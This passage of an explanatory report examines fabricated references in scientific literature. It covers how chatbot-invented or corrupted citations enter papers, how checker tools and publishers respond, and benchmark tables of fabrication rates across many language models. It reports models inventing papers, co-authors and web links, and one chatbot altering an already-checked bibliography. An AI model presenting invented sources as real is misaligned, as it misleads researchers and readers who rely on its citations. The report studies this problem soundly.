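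A raw count of unmatched references would therefore mean very little. But Zhao and colleagues used the same procedure for every year, so most of these errors are also in the baseline and cancel out when the years are compared. An error that became more common over time would not cancel out. For example, databases take a while to add new papers, so works cited in August 2025 were more likely to be missing than works cited in 2022. The Google Scholar search should have caught many of these, and the students' hand check of references from that summer found no sign of a large distortion.

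Changes in indexing are a weaker alternative explanation for the rise. If PubMed Central had added many careless journals after 2023, its rate of false references would have risen even without AI, but this could not have raised the rate on arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN as well. SSRN did begin to take more papers from outside the social sciences, but the rise remained when the researchers counted only social science papers.

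People could also have invented the references themselves. Resnik and Hosseini (2026), in *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct*, suspect that this is rare and know of no reported case. It would also be odd for thousands of researchers to start doing this within two years of ChatGPT's release. Nick Morley, a co-founder of Grounded AI, told Naddaf and Quill that the citation problems of 2025 are of a different kind from those his team saw before language models spread.

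Investigators cannot identify the source of a false published reference by asking models for references and seeing whether it comes up again. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the models rarely repeated the published inventions and usually invented a different reference instead. A model that picks each word partly at random will seldom repeat an invention, so this result does not rule out the models as the source.

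Counts elsewhere since May have also found increases. *Growing number of phantom citations in scientific articles* (2026), published by Cursor, the news site of Eindhoven University of Technology, reports that the share of Dutch articles citing nonexistent publications has increased sevenfold since ChatGPT was released, in fields from psychology to cancer research.

Paper mills are harder to rule out. Topaz and colleagues found the same two core authors on 11 papers in one surgical journal in 2025, with 15 fabricated references on subjects as far apart as gene-editing diagnostics and gut bacteria. Topaz told Retraction Watch that the false references were concentrated at large open-access publishers, where paper mills are also thought to be most active, though the audit covered only open-access papers. Paper mills do not easily explain why most affected papers have just one or two false references,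 or why the rise reached preprint servers, where authorship carries less prestige and is therefore harder to sell. A mill that needed a bibliography quickly would probably also use a language model to produce it.

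## How nonexistent references enter the record and how publishers respond

An invented reference is published only if an author puts it in a manuscript and nobody removes it. Retraction notices and authors' explanations show that this can happen even when authors chose real papers to cite or thought they had checked everything.

### From a chatbot's answer to a reference list

In September 2025, *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, published a commentary on lymphoid structures in the ageing brain. 李 and 梅 (2026) report in *谁的锅？* that its two authors used Microsoft Copilot to turn a list of PubMed numbers into formatted references and did not check the output. Most of the dozen or more works it cited were in no public database. *PNAS* retracted the commentary on 6 July 2026, partly because the authors had also used AI to make a figure, which the journal forbids.

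If the PubMed numbers were right, the authors had chosen real papers and the errors arose when the references were formatted. A PubMed number does not contain a paper's title or authors, so a model that has not memorised which paper the number belongs to and does not look it up can only guess. Ordinary reference software would have fetched the correct records in seconds.

Brett Duane and his coauthors asked ChatGPT for literature for their *International Dental Journal* article, which was about using ChatGPT to estimate the carbon emissions of dental practices and which credited Guillaume Cabanac with a paper in *Nature*. Duane told Naddaf and Quill that the team had independently verified all the references ChatGPT suggested, yet the corrupted one still got in. Maxim Topaz, who led the *Lancet* audit, had a similar experience with a chatbot that was only supposed to polish the prose. Checking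 a bibliography once is evidently not enough if a model can still change the text afterwards.

In other cases the cause is unknown. In May 2026, the *Journal of Further and Higher Education* published an editorial by its two editors and deputy editor on attacks on academic freedom. The EDU Ledger's *Journal Editors Use Fake Citations In Their Own Op-Ed* (2026) reports that at least nine of the editorial's 31 references were fabricated or misattributed. The publisher, Taylor & Francis, was already investigating when Retraction Watch's *Editors of higher education journal coauthor editorial with fake references* (2026) appeared in September. Retraction Watch's *Publisher retracts editorial by education journal's editors for fake references* (2026) reports that Taylor & Francis retracted the editorial on 12 November because the authors' answers had not resolved its concerns.

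Peer review can also fail for reasons unrelated to AI. In May 2026, the *Journal of Medical Ethics* retracted a paper whose only author, an American high-school student, had used generative AI to find and understand sources. 李 and 梅 report that the journal also found evidence that someone had manipulated the peer review, but declined to give details.

A survey in *GhostCite* helps explain why authors miss false references. It had 97 respondents, and 39 of the 94 who gave valid answers (41.5%) said they copy BibTeX entries without checking them. (BibTeX is a format for storing references that typesetting software turns into a bibliography.) Most respondents get their entries from Google Scholar's "Cite" button, and most of those entries will be fine, so the 41.5% figure does not measure how many paste in references from chatbots. But an author who copies entries without checking them would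 also miss an invented one. Among the 75 respondents who use AI tools for research, 13 cite papers that an AI suggested without reading them, and 31 come across hallucinated citations often or very often.

Reviewers provide little protection against fake references. Of the 30 reviewers in the survey, 23 said they do not check references thoroughly, and 24 said they have never suspected that a submission contained fake ones. The sample is small, and the researchers recruited people through social media and emails to computer scientists, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere. People also tend to exaggerate their diligence in surveys, so the number who check thoroughly may be even lower.

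### How a false reference comes to look real

After a paper is published, other authors can copy a false reference from its bibliography. The *GhostCite* team found the same wrong title in 16 papers from three AI conferences. They cite "AugMix: A simple method to improve robustness and uncertainty under data shift", but the real title is "AugMix: A Simple Data Processing Method to Improve Robustness and Uncertainty". The error probably came from OpenReview, a website that hosts conference submissions, whose citation button returned the wrong title. This corrupted reference can be explained without a language model, but a reference to a nonexistent work can spread the same way.

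Google Scholar adds to the problem, as Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, explains in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*. Google Scholar's software extracts the references from each paper it indexes and tries to match them to works it already has. If it finds no match, it may create a record from the reference alone. The record is labeled "CITATION" and usually has no link, but it shows a title, authors and a count of the papers that cite it. These records are useful for real works that Google Scholar can't reach, such as books that exist only in print. But an invented paper can get the same kind of record as an obscure real one, and each author who trusts the record and cites the paper raises its count.

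Tay looked into one such paper, which had 43 citations on Google Scholar. Its supposed authors had published on the subject in 2019 and 2020 but had not written this paper. When Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT to find it, ChatGPT replied that the paper existed and linked to a journal web page that only cited it. A web search is therefore not a reliable check if it finds only other citations of the nonexistent paper.

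Some papers citing this nonexistent work are dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT was released. If the dates are right, a person probably created the reference, perhaps by merging two real papers or misremembering one. Tay warns that the citing papers come from very poor sources and their dates may be wrong, so this example is weak evidence at best.

*GhostCite* gives better evidence that language models are not the only source. In its sample of computer science papers, between 0.76% and 0.98% had at least one invalid citation each year from 2020 to 2024, and the share rose to 1.61% in 2025. About four in five of the invalid citations found over the whole period were untraceable, but the count also includes corrupted references like the AugMix one. Although some of the untraceable ones may be real works that are hard to find, people were clearly putting untraceable references into papers before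 chatbots made it easy.

Some databases create records for works they cannot find, but according to Tay, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar appear to show only references they can match to a work in their index. If the matching is too loose, they can still attach an invented reference to a real paper with a similar title. This gives the invented reference a working link and adds a false citation to the real paper's record.

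### How automated checkers work and why they err

Most checking tools look up each reference in several databases and score how well it matches the best record. Abbonato (2026), in *CheckIfExist*, describes a free tool that works as follows:

1. It removes formatting commands from the reference and searches Crossref, keeping the top three results. If there are none, it tries Semantic Scholar.
2. It scores the similarity of the titles from 0 to 100 by counting single-character edits, as Sakai and colleagues did.
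3. It calculates the percentage of the authors in the database record whose surnames appear in the reference.
4. If the titles are more than 80% similar but the author score is below 90, the confidence is the title score minus half of the author shortfall. A reference with a perfect title but only half of the right authors would get 100 − 0.5 × 50 = 75, before deductions for other faults.
5. If the match scores below 70 or any detail disagrees, the tool also searches Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex and compares the three lists of authors. It flags any name that is not on all three as possibly fabricated.

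The last step is meant to catch invented co-authors, but it can also flag real ones. Suppose only Crossref has a record of an article in a small regional journal, and a reference to it gives the wrong year. The wrong year triggers the extra searches, which find nothing, so none of the authors are on all three lists. Under the published algorithm, the tool would flag them all.

Foreign-language journals cause trouble for the same reason, and authors often translate the titles, which lowers the similarity score. Missing DOIs are another common cause of false alarms because the software then has to search by title. Tay ran 100 references through a different checker, Scholar Sidekick, which flagged seven as particularly suspicious, but all seven were real. Some had no DOI, some had appeared under different titles in different versions, and one was missing a word from its title ("Unseen" instead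 of "Cite Unseen"). Naddaf and Quill checked references flagged by Grounded AI's tool and found that journals' differing reference styles also cause false alarms.

Two teams have measured how often checkers make mistakes. Badalova and Mayr's test included 33 faulty references as well as the 71 sound ones. In *CiteAudit*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared their own checker with GPTZero's and several general-purpose models, using 467 faulty and 2,889 correct references from real papers and databases. Both teams counted references to real works with wrong details as faulty.

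| Checker | Tested by | Faulty references caught | Correct references wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | Badalova and Mayr | 97% | 51% |
| CheckIfExist | Badalova and Mayr | 94% | 48% |
| Hallucinator | Badalova and Mayr | 88% | 39% |
| HalRef | Badalova and Mayr | 73% | 75% |
| HalluCiteChecker | Badalova and Mayr | 55% | 28% |
| CiteAudit | Shi and colleagues | 95% | 5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Shi and colleagues | 75% | 14% |
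| GPTZero | Shi and colleagues | 72% | 47% |
| GPT-5.2 | Shi and colleagues | 78% | 48% |

CiteAudit looks far better than the rest, but its developers designed the test and decided what counted as a fault. The two halves of the table also aren't directly comparable, because Badalova and Mayr's references came from three documents. The general-purpose models have since been replaced by newer ones.

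Shi and colleagues also ran a larger test in which the correct references were clean entries from official sources and the faulty ones were deliberately altered. They describe the results of the two tests as consistent, noting that GPTZero caught 72% of the faulty references in both. But false alarms were much more common in the real-world test. GPT-5.2 flagged nearly half of the correct references there, compared with none of the 3,586 clean references in the larger test, and GPTZero's false alarm rate was 47%, compared with 17%. A checker's accuracy on clean data therefore doesn't reliably predict its accuracy on actual bibliographies.

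When few references are false, even a 5% false-alarm rate makes most flags wrong. Suppose a publisher runs CiteAudit on 10,000 references, of which 27 do not exist (the rate that Zhao and colleagues estimated for PubMed Central) and the rest are correct. At the measured rates, it would flag about 26 of the nonexistent references and 514 real ones, so only about one flag in 20 would be right. With 50 references per paper, an editor would have to look up two or three per paper by hand. That is manageable and much less work than checking all 50, but the flags are wrong too often for the publisher to reject papers automatically.

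Checkers can also pass references they should reject. Some journals' tools mainly check formatting and whether DOIs work, according to Tay, so a nonexistent paper without a DOI would get through. None of the tools in the table can catch an unsupported citation. Mohammad Hosseini told Retraction Watch that AI-generated citations that are inaccurate, biased or incomplete are a bigger problem than wholly invented ones, and much harder to detect.

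### What happens to manuscripts with false references

The preprint server arXiv has one of the harshest penalties. In 2026, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced that authors could lose the right to submit for a year if there was "incontrovertible evidence" that they had not checked a language model's output. Examples included hallucinated references, leftover chatbot comments, and placeholder data left in place of real results. After that year, arXiv will take their papers only if a peer-reviewed venue has accepted them first. Dietterich announced the penalty in a thread on X and discussed it with *Nature*, but Tay notes that it did not appear on a formal page of arXiv's website.

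The condition that follows the ban may hurt researchers more than the ban, because they use arXiv mainly to share work before peer review. The condition is less useful as a safeguard against false references, because peer review misses most of those in papers that get published. Requiring incontrovertible evidence is sensible because the checkers produce many false alarms. But such evidence is hard to get, since an author could have copied a nonexistent reference from Google Scholar without using a language model.

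Publishers' rules differ. Springer Nature told Naddaf and Quill that it withdraws submissions found to contain hallucinated citations. Sage and Taylor & Francis may reject the manuscript, but they sometimes let authors revise it if the conclusions still stand and nothing points to wider misconduct. Wiley may ask authors to clarify minor issues. Taylor & Francis told Retraction Watch that it usually rejects a submission if the problematic references are more than a small proportion of the total or substantially affect the manuscript's integrity.

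Individual editors can be stricter than their publishers. Alison Johnston co-edits the *Review of International Political Economy*, a Taylor & Francis journal, and rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references. Johnston uses plagiarism software to find references that only partly match published bibliographies, then checks those by hand. The journal does not let authors resubmit a manuscript that contained a hallucinated citation.

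Screening before peer review is becoming more common. IOP Publishing runs Grounded AI's tool on submissions to all the journals it owns, and Frontiers' in-house tool flags possible reference problems in about 5% of manuscripts, though some of the problems turn out to be harmless. 李 and 梅 report that a spokesperson for the *Science* journals said the journals use automated checks and had found no fake references in their published papers.

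Joe Shockman of Grounded AI told Naddaf and Quill that the company's tool flags about ten times as many suspicious citations in submissions as in published papers. Publishers therefore seem to stop most of these citations, though not necessarily because anyone notices them. Journals also reject many manuscripts for unrelated reasons, and careless papers probably make up a large share of those.

### Correction, retraction and delay

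Once a paper is in print, the journal has to decide whether to correct it, retract it or leave it alone. Chris Graf, Springer Nature's director of research integrity, says the company corrects papers when the authors can document the cause of the error, such as a translation tool, and show that the rest of the paper is reliable. He says hallucinated references more often reflect wider problems with the content. Springer Nature retracted a machine-learning book after failing to verify 25 of its 46 references. It also retracted an article in which 12 of the 14 references reportedly did not exist.

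The *International Dental Journal* responded more mildly. Cabanac reported the false reference in January 2026 on PubPeer, a website where people comment on published papers, and in March the journal replaced it with a reference to the actual preprint. This was reasonable because the paper had only one bad reference, the work it was meant to cite exists, and an author explained the mistake.

Retractions seem to happen faster when authors cooperate. In December 2025, a Springer Nature journal retracted a paper on fertility in Hong Kong at the corresponding author's request, only two months after publishing it. That author also stepped down as an associate dean at the University of Hong Kong.

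Another Springer Nature journal has been much slower to respond. In November 2025, the *DARU Journal of Pharmaceutical Sciences* published an article that criticised PubPeer as open to "misuse" and "hyper-skepticism" and cited a nonexistent *Nature* paper attributed to Ivan Oransky, a co-founder of Retraction Watch. PubPeer users soon pointed out five references that did not seem to exist and three with wrong DOIs or links. A year later, the journal had not updated the article, according to Retraction Watch's *A year later, Springer Nature journal hasn't updated article with fake reference* (2026). Slow responses appear to be normal, as publishers had acted on fewer than 2% of the affected papers in the *Lancet* audit when the researchers checked.

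People named in false references usually aren't told. Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026) reports that the editor of *Disability Studies Quarterly* did write to scholars whom an author had falsely cited. One of them, Sarah Richardson, had seen hallucinated citations in students' work but was surprised to find one with her own name on it. Such messages take little effort to send, and the supposed author is the best person to confirm whether a paper exists.

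### Whether a false reference is research misconduct

Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, two former editors of leading American medical journals, argue that journals should retract any paper with a fabricated reference. In a commentary published with the *Lancet* audit, they write that authors are responsible for everything in a paper and that retractions might make other authors check their references more carefully. They also consider a fabricated reference consistent with research misconduct.

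The survey in *GhostCite* somewhat supports their argument about deterrence. Of the 94 respondents, 86 said that authors bear the main responsibility for accurate citations, yet 39 copy entries without checking. Most researchers evidently accept the duty in principle, so reminding them of it may achieve less than penalizing them for ignoring it.

The main objection to treating fabricated references as misconduct is that misconduct requires more than a serious error. US federal rules define it as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism committed intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. Renee Hoch, who heads publication ethics at the publisher PLOS, told Retraction Watch that PLOS does not automatically classify fabricated references as misconduct, because the definition involves intent and it is up to institutions to decide. An author who pastes in a chatbot's bibliography without looking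 at it is arguably reckless, but it is much harder to say that of an author who checked the list and missed one false entry, or who copied a false reference from a database.

In *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct*, David Resnik and Mohammad Hosseini argue that whether such citations count as misconduct depends on how the paper uses them. They rule out plagiarism, because citing a nonexistent work takes nothing from anyone. Fabrication normally means making up data, and citations are not usually data. But in a review or a study of citation patterns, the cited works can be the data behind the paper's conclusions, and they argue that citing nonexistent works then amounts to fabricating data.

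Under this test, an invented trial in a systematic review of a drug could be misconduct, because it would count as evidence that the drug works. An invented reference would not be misconduct if it supported a remark in a laboratory study's introduction that a disease is common. The test is harder to apply to a paper like the *PNAS* commentary, which interpreted other people's findings and reported no data of its own.

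Resnik would also let the role of the citation determine whether a journal retracts the paper. Topaz agrees, and thinks a correction is more proportionate when a paper has one or two incidental false references, because many probably come from honest mistakes. Cabanac takes a harder line, comparing a paper with hallucinated citations to "a plane flying with inexistent bolts", but would have the publisher issue a prompt warning and then assess whether to correct or retract the paper. Bauchner and Rivara want automatic retraction.

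Resnik and Hosseini's test works better for misconduct than for retraction. A finding of misconduct can end a career, so it makes sense to reserve it for cases where the paper's conclusions depend on the invented references. To retract a paper, a journal only has to decide whether readers can still trust it. A dozen invented references in an introduction are a good reason not to trust it, even if none affects the results. *PNAS* retracted the commentary without having to decide whether its authors had committed misconduct.

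Misconduct is also difficult to prove. Sweden's national committee on research misconduct dismissed a case against a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University whose recent book allegedly contained hallucinated references. The professor denied that any were fabricated and blamed "ordinary editing mistakes", according to Retraction Watch's *'Give this paper a good review'*.

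## Whether the models of 2026 still invent references

*The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026), a Stanford University study released in November, retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. One of these was Walters and Wilder's finding that GPT-3.5 had invented 55% of the references in its student essays. Given the same prompts, GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented any. Turner (2026), in a blog post about the study, *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, puts the rate of invented references for the best current models at or near zero. The headline of Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) for 28 November, "Hallucinated references may be a thing of the past", probably refers to this study.

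This is real progress, but on an easy task, because the prompts ask about subjects like Stonehenge and Brexit, which have plenty of well-known books to cite. Queen and Zou call a finding expired once the effect has shrunk to a fifth of its original size or less. An average rate of up to 11% would meet that threshold here, and some models still invent references. Queen and Zou class two related findings as only weakened: models still make things up in specialised fields and still recommend software packages that do not exist.

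Other tests from 2026, using requests for references on narrower topics, found much higher rates, but the newest model tested dates from May, so it is unclear how models released in the autumn would do on such topics. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra came out after Queen and Zou's study. The closest evidence for Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 models comes from AA-Omniscience, which hardly covers references.

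### Twenty-six models answering from memory

Maxim Topaz, who led the *Lancet* audit, and five colleagues reported the most detailed of the harder tests in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*. They took 69 passages from published papers, removed one reference from each, and asked models from eight developers to supply it. The models had to give the title, authors, journal, year, and a PubMed number or DOI. The team had already identified 50 of the removed references as fabricated. The other 19 were real.

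The researchers ran the models in April and July 2026 without web search and got 24,518 usable responses. Software searched for each title in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar, and the researchers reviewed every close match by hand. If they found no such title, they counted the reference as fabricated.

In the table, "real paper" includes responses with a real title but no identifier that led to it. The last column gives an adjusted rate, calculated from the published figures, that leaves out responses in which the model declined. The models are in order of this rate.

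| Model | Released | Real paper | Fabricated | Declined | Fabricated, without declined responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Sep 2025 | 84.4% | 13.0% | 2.6% | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | Apr 2026 | 85.2% | 14.5% | 0.2% | 14.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | 81.1% | 18.5% | 0.3% | 18.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 37.7% | 10.2% | 52.1% | 21.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Jan 2025 | 66.3% | 33.6% | 0.1% | 33.6% |
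| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 64.1% | 35.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | Dec 2025 | 63.0% | 36.4% | 0.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | Apr 2025 | 61.8% | 38.1% | 0.1% | 38.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Oct 2025 | 52.5% | 32.7% | 14.9% | 38.4% |
| Grok 4.3 | Apr 2026 | 59.6% | 40.2% | 0.2% | 40.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Aug 2025 | 56.1% | 43.9% | 0.0% | 43.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Apr 2025 | 51.7% | 48.1% | 0.1% | 48.1% |
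| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Mar 2025 | 49.4% | 50.6% | 0.0% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Mar 2024 | 46.4% | 53.5% | 0.0% | 53.5% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | Aug 2025 | 43.6% | 56.4% | 0.0% | 56.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Mar 2023 | 38.6% | 61.2% | 0.1% | 61.3% |
| Mistral Small | Mar 2026 | 28.5% | 71.4% | 0.0% | 71.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | Jul 2025 | 23.9% | 76.1% | 0.0% | 76.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Apr 2025 | 23.2% | 76.7% | 0.1% | 76.8% |
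| gpt-oss-120b | Aug 2025 | 21.3% | 78.6% | 0.0% | 78.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Apr 2025 | 16.9% | 81.4% | 1.7% | 82.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Jul 2024 | 16.6% | 83.4% | 0.0% | 83.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | Apr 2025 | 10.5% | 89.0% | 0.6% | 89.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Aug 2025 | 10.4% | 89.2% | 0.4% | 89.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Apr 2025 | 8.4% | 91.7% | 0.0% | 91.7% |
| Ministral 3B | Dec 2025 | 1.6% | 98.4% | 0.0% | 98.4% |

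Claude Opus 4.8 has the lowest fabrication rate across all responses, but it declined more than half the time. Without the declined responses, it drops from first to fourth, behind Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Haiku 4.5, the only other model to decline often, falls from fifth to ninth. The order of the top four is uncertain because Opus 4.8 gave only about 183 references and the team tested some models on fewer passages than others.

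Across all responses, the fabrication rate was 55.4%. That average is a poor guide to current practice because the researchers included GPT-3.5 and several very small models. The rate for the five models first released in 2026 was 35.3%, but half of their fabricated references came from Mistral Small. The rate for the other four was about 24%.

For every developer with models of different sizes in the test, the smallest model produced the fewest references that the researchers could verify. Release date was a less reliable guide than size, since GPT-4o-mini invented far more references than the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. Someone who uses a company's free or cheap model could therefore get far fewer verifiable references than someone who uses its best one.

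### How the request and the matching rule change the rate

Naser's March 2026 comparison covers ten models, most of them small and also tested without search. Under its strict matching rule, which requires a score of at least 80, fabrication rates range from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. With a minimum score of 65, the range is 9.3% to 23.8%, and the combined rate for all ten models falls from 42% to 17%.

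The looser rule is probably closer to the truth, because nearly all the references Naser sampled from the disputed band were genuine, though a language model with web search did the checking. Naser's rates for "recent" and "seminal" references are both above the overall 42%, so they can't be averages over all the prompts.

The choice of rule also affects how much the models seem to have improved. Under the strict rule, OpenAI's small models improved from 45.3% for GPT-4o-mini to 11.4% for GPT-5-mini. Under the looser one, they improved only from 16.7% to 9.3%. Anthropic's small models got worse, from 48.8% for Claude Haiku 3.5 to 56.8% for Haiku 4.5 under the strict rule and from 19.2% to 22.8% under the looser one.

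Given the same prompts, GPT-5-mini gave 3,555 references and GPT-4o-mini gave 7,824. GPT-5-mini's real references were also to better-known papers, with a median of 1,036 citations compared with 743 for GPT-4o-mini's. Part of GPT-5-mini's low rate of invented references may therefore come from giving shorter lists and keeping to famous papers, a mild form of abstention that counts of outright refusals don't include.

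*GhostCite* tested 13 models from 2024 and 2025 in 40 areas of computer science, asking for exactly 10, 20 or 30 references at a time, so the models were not free to give a shorter list. The share of invented references ranged from 14.2% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 94.9% for Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B. GPT-5 invented 50.9%, much more than the smaller GPT-5-mini did in Naser's test. The quota may not be the main reason for the gap, because the two tests covered different topics and asking for 30 references instead of 10 made no consistent difference.

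A model's fabrication rate varies too much between tests to be given as a single figure. DeepSeek-V3.1, which is in all three tests, invented 14% of its references in computer science, between 14% and 29% in Naser's four fields (depending on the rule), and 44% for the biomedical passages.

Models can give less reliable references when the prompt restricts the publication year. In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026) asked four older models for references to support 144 claims, again without search. An automated search of Crossref and Semantic Scholar confirmed at most 47.5% of any model's references, and fewer when the prompt limited the years. The search will have missed some real works, so not every unconfirmed reference was invented. The effect of the year limits fits Naser's finding that models do worse when asked for recent work. A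 limit rules out some of the papers a model can cite most accurately, but the model must still produce references.

### Agreement between models as a filter

A researcher without access to a database could ask several models the same question and keep only the references that at least two of them give. In Naser's data, 16.5% of the titles that only one model gave matched a real paper, compared with 87.4% for two models, 91.8% for three and 97% for five or more. Models that invent references usually invent different ones, while a famous paper is in all of their training data.

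The filter has two weaknesses. Related models share more of their output, so their agreement is weaker evidence. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano shared 54% of their combined titles, while most pairs shared 15% to 25%. The filter also throws out real but obscure papers, which are often the ones a researcher most needs help finding. Searching Crossref for each title costs less than querying three models and does not have this bias.

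### References that nobody asked for

Naser also gave the models the same questions without requesting references, and none of the 3,030 responses contained a formal citation. Naser concludes that prompts cause models to hallucinate citations, but this is too broad, because models cite papers unprompted in some kinds of work.

Models also invent references in mathematics. For *RESEARCHMATH-14K*, Son, Yi and colleagues (2026) collected 14,056 research-level problems from papers and lists of open questions, and had two open models write 220,000 attempted solutions to use as training data. A proof can rely on a theorem from an earlier paper, and a model that is stuck can invent both the theorem and the paper. The team had to filter out attempts with fabricated citations. One of the two models was gpt-oss-120b, which fabricated 78.6% of its references in the biomedical test.

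Son and colleagues also find that newer open models cite more often than older ones, which exposes users to more false references. They conjecture that the increase comes from training with search tools. A model that learns to search and then cite what it found may keep citing when it has no search tool. This is plausible, but testing it would require training copies of the same model with and without search tools.

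If newer models do cite more, the number of invented references per answer could rise even as the fabrication rate falls. Suppose one model gives one reference per answer and invents 40% of its references, while its successor gives three per answer and invents 20%. The rate halves, but the average number of invented references per answer rises from 0.4 to 0.6.

### When models can search

Most chatbots that researchers use can now search the web. The tests of search-enabled models mostly measure something other than invented papers, though.

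Rao and Callison-Burch gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the title and first author of a real paper, as a researcher might, and asked for the BibTeX entry. The models could hardly invent the paper, since the prompt had already named it. What the test shows is how well they fill in the rest. They searched for 97.4% of the entries, and still did much worse on papers that were unlikely to be in their training data:

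| Papers | Details correct | Page numbers correct | DOIs correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly cited, 2010–2022 | 92.7% | 93.2% | 90.0% |
| Rarely cited, 2015–2025 | 82.0% | 74.9% | 73.0% |
| Published in 2025 or 2026 | 65.0% | 41.4% | 52.2% |

The models evidently still relied on memory for famous papers, because the three rows would be much closer together if they had only copied what they found. Search engines may also have had poorer records of the newest papers, though. Gemini 3 Flash got 83.4% of the details right even for the newest papers, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.6 dropped from 93.4% on the famous papers to 54.7% on the newest. Google's search tool may be better at finding these details.

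Most of these errors are avoidable. Rao and Callison-Burch built a tool that fetches a paper's official record, then had the models correct their entries against that record. The share of fully correct entries rose from 50.9% to 78.3%. Correcting in a separate step worked better than letting the model look up the record while writing the entry, and it introduced fewer new errors (0.8% compared with 4.8%).

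Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the web links that search-enabled models give as sources. They classed a dead link as stale if the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had a copy of the page, and as hallucinated if it did not. Of ten models and agents from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest rate of hallucinated links, at 3.0%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's "deep research" mode, which runs many searches and writes a long report, had the highest, at 13.3%.

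Rao and colleagues consider these rates conservative, but a real page that disappeared before the archive saved it would count as hallucinated. The rates also don't measure how often models invent papers, because a model can cite a real document at a wrong address. Still, the archive had no copy of any dead link from four of OpenAI's models. If those links had come from search results, some should have pointed to pages that once existed, so the models were probably composing web addresses the way they compose DOIs.

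The paper also reports that deep research agents hallucinate links at a higher rate than ordinary models with search, 10.7% compared with 4.8%. However, the test included only two agents, and the difference comes entirely from Gemini's. OpenAI's agent had a rate of 3.5%, lower than most of the ordinary models. Gemini's agent also gave 113 links per question, and few readers will check that many.

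Giving models a tool to test whether their links work cut the share of dead links in final answers from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rates after checking may be slightly too low, because the paper elsewhere puts GPT-5.1's remaining hallucinated links at 1.8%. The tool also could not classify between 10% and 20% of the links, often because a website blocked it, though most of the unclassified links in a sample were accessible.

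*GhostCite* is the exception to this fairly encouraging picture, since turning on web search made no consistent difference to the fabrication rates it measured. The researchers take this as a sign that the models' knowledge of the literature is fundamentally limited, but a model that searches properly does not need to know the literature. More likely, the models searched badly or ignored what they found. The result is also harder to interpret because the researchers changed the prompt at the same time to ask for step-by-step reasoning.

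Specialised systems may do better than general chatbots. OpenScholar, described in *Nature* in 2026, retrieves scientific papers before it writes about them, and its developers reported that it hallucinated fewer citations than GPT-4o. Turner objects that GPT-4o was long out of date by then. The comparison suggests that retrieval helps, but it doesn't show that a researcher in late 2026 would be better off with OpenScholar than with an ordinary chatbot that can search.

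### The errors that remain

As models invent fewer papers, corrupted references, which name a real paper but get another detail wrong, become the larger problem. In the biomedical test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest adjusted fabrication rate, but only 19.9% of its responses were right in every detail. About 64% of its responses were corrupted references, five times as many as were invented. For GPT-5.5, 37% were corrupted and 14.5% invented. Claude Opus 4.6 got the most references entirely right (54.6%), with 26.5% corrupted and 18.5% invented.

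Among references with a real title and a working identifier, the models gave the correct list of authors in only 51.7%, compared with 97.1% for the journal and 95.8% for the year. In the wrong lists, the first author was typically right and the co-authors were made up. Niimi had seen GPT-4.1 do the same with a machine-learning paper in 2025. An editor who checks only that the DOI works and the first author matches will miss this error, which denies some researchers credit for their work and gives it to others.

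The models also gave some real titles with another paper's identifier. One model gave the correct title of a study of fat tissue and heart disease but the PubMed number of a paper on orthodontics.

None of these tests measures how often a real paper fails to support the claim it is cited for. The biomedical researchers checked whether each paper existed, but not whether it supported the passage. A model could therefore improve its score by citing a famous paper that is only loosely relevant.

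Checking whether a source supports a claim is harder than checking whether the source exists. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* describes a test in which models looked for faulty citations to court cases. GPT-5, with access to legal databases and the web, caught every nonexistent case but only 84.0% of the citations that misrepresented what a case said. The models were checking citations rather than writing them, and scientific papers may be harder or easier to check than judgments. But the result suggests that tools will largely solve the problem of citations to nonexistent works before they solve the problem of citations that misrepresent real ones.

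### More knowledge, search or abstention

In the biomedical test, newer OpenAI models fabricated fewer references even though they almost never abstained. The fabrication rate fell from 61.2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 14.5% for GPT-5.5, and the share of responses that named a real paper rose from 38.6% to 85.2%. None of OpenAI's models declined more than 0.5% of the time, and none could search, so the improvement must have come from what the models had learned, or from a greater tendency to cite papers they had learned well. Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess because tests give no credit for abstaining, but these results suggest that this may not be the main obstacle to reducing fabrication.

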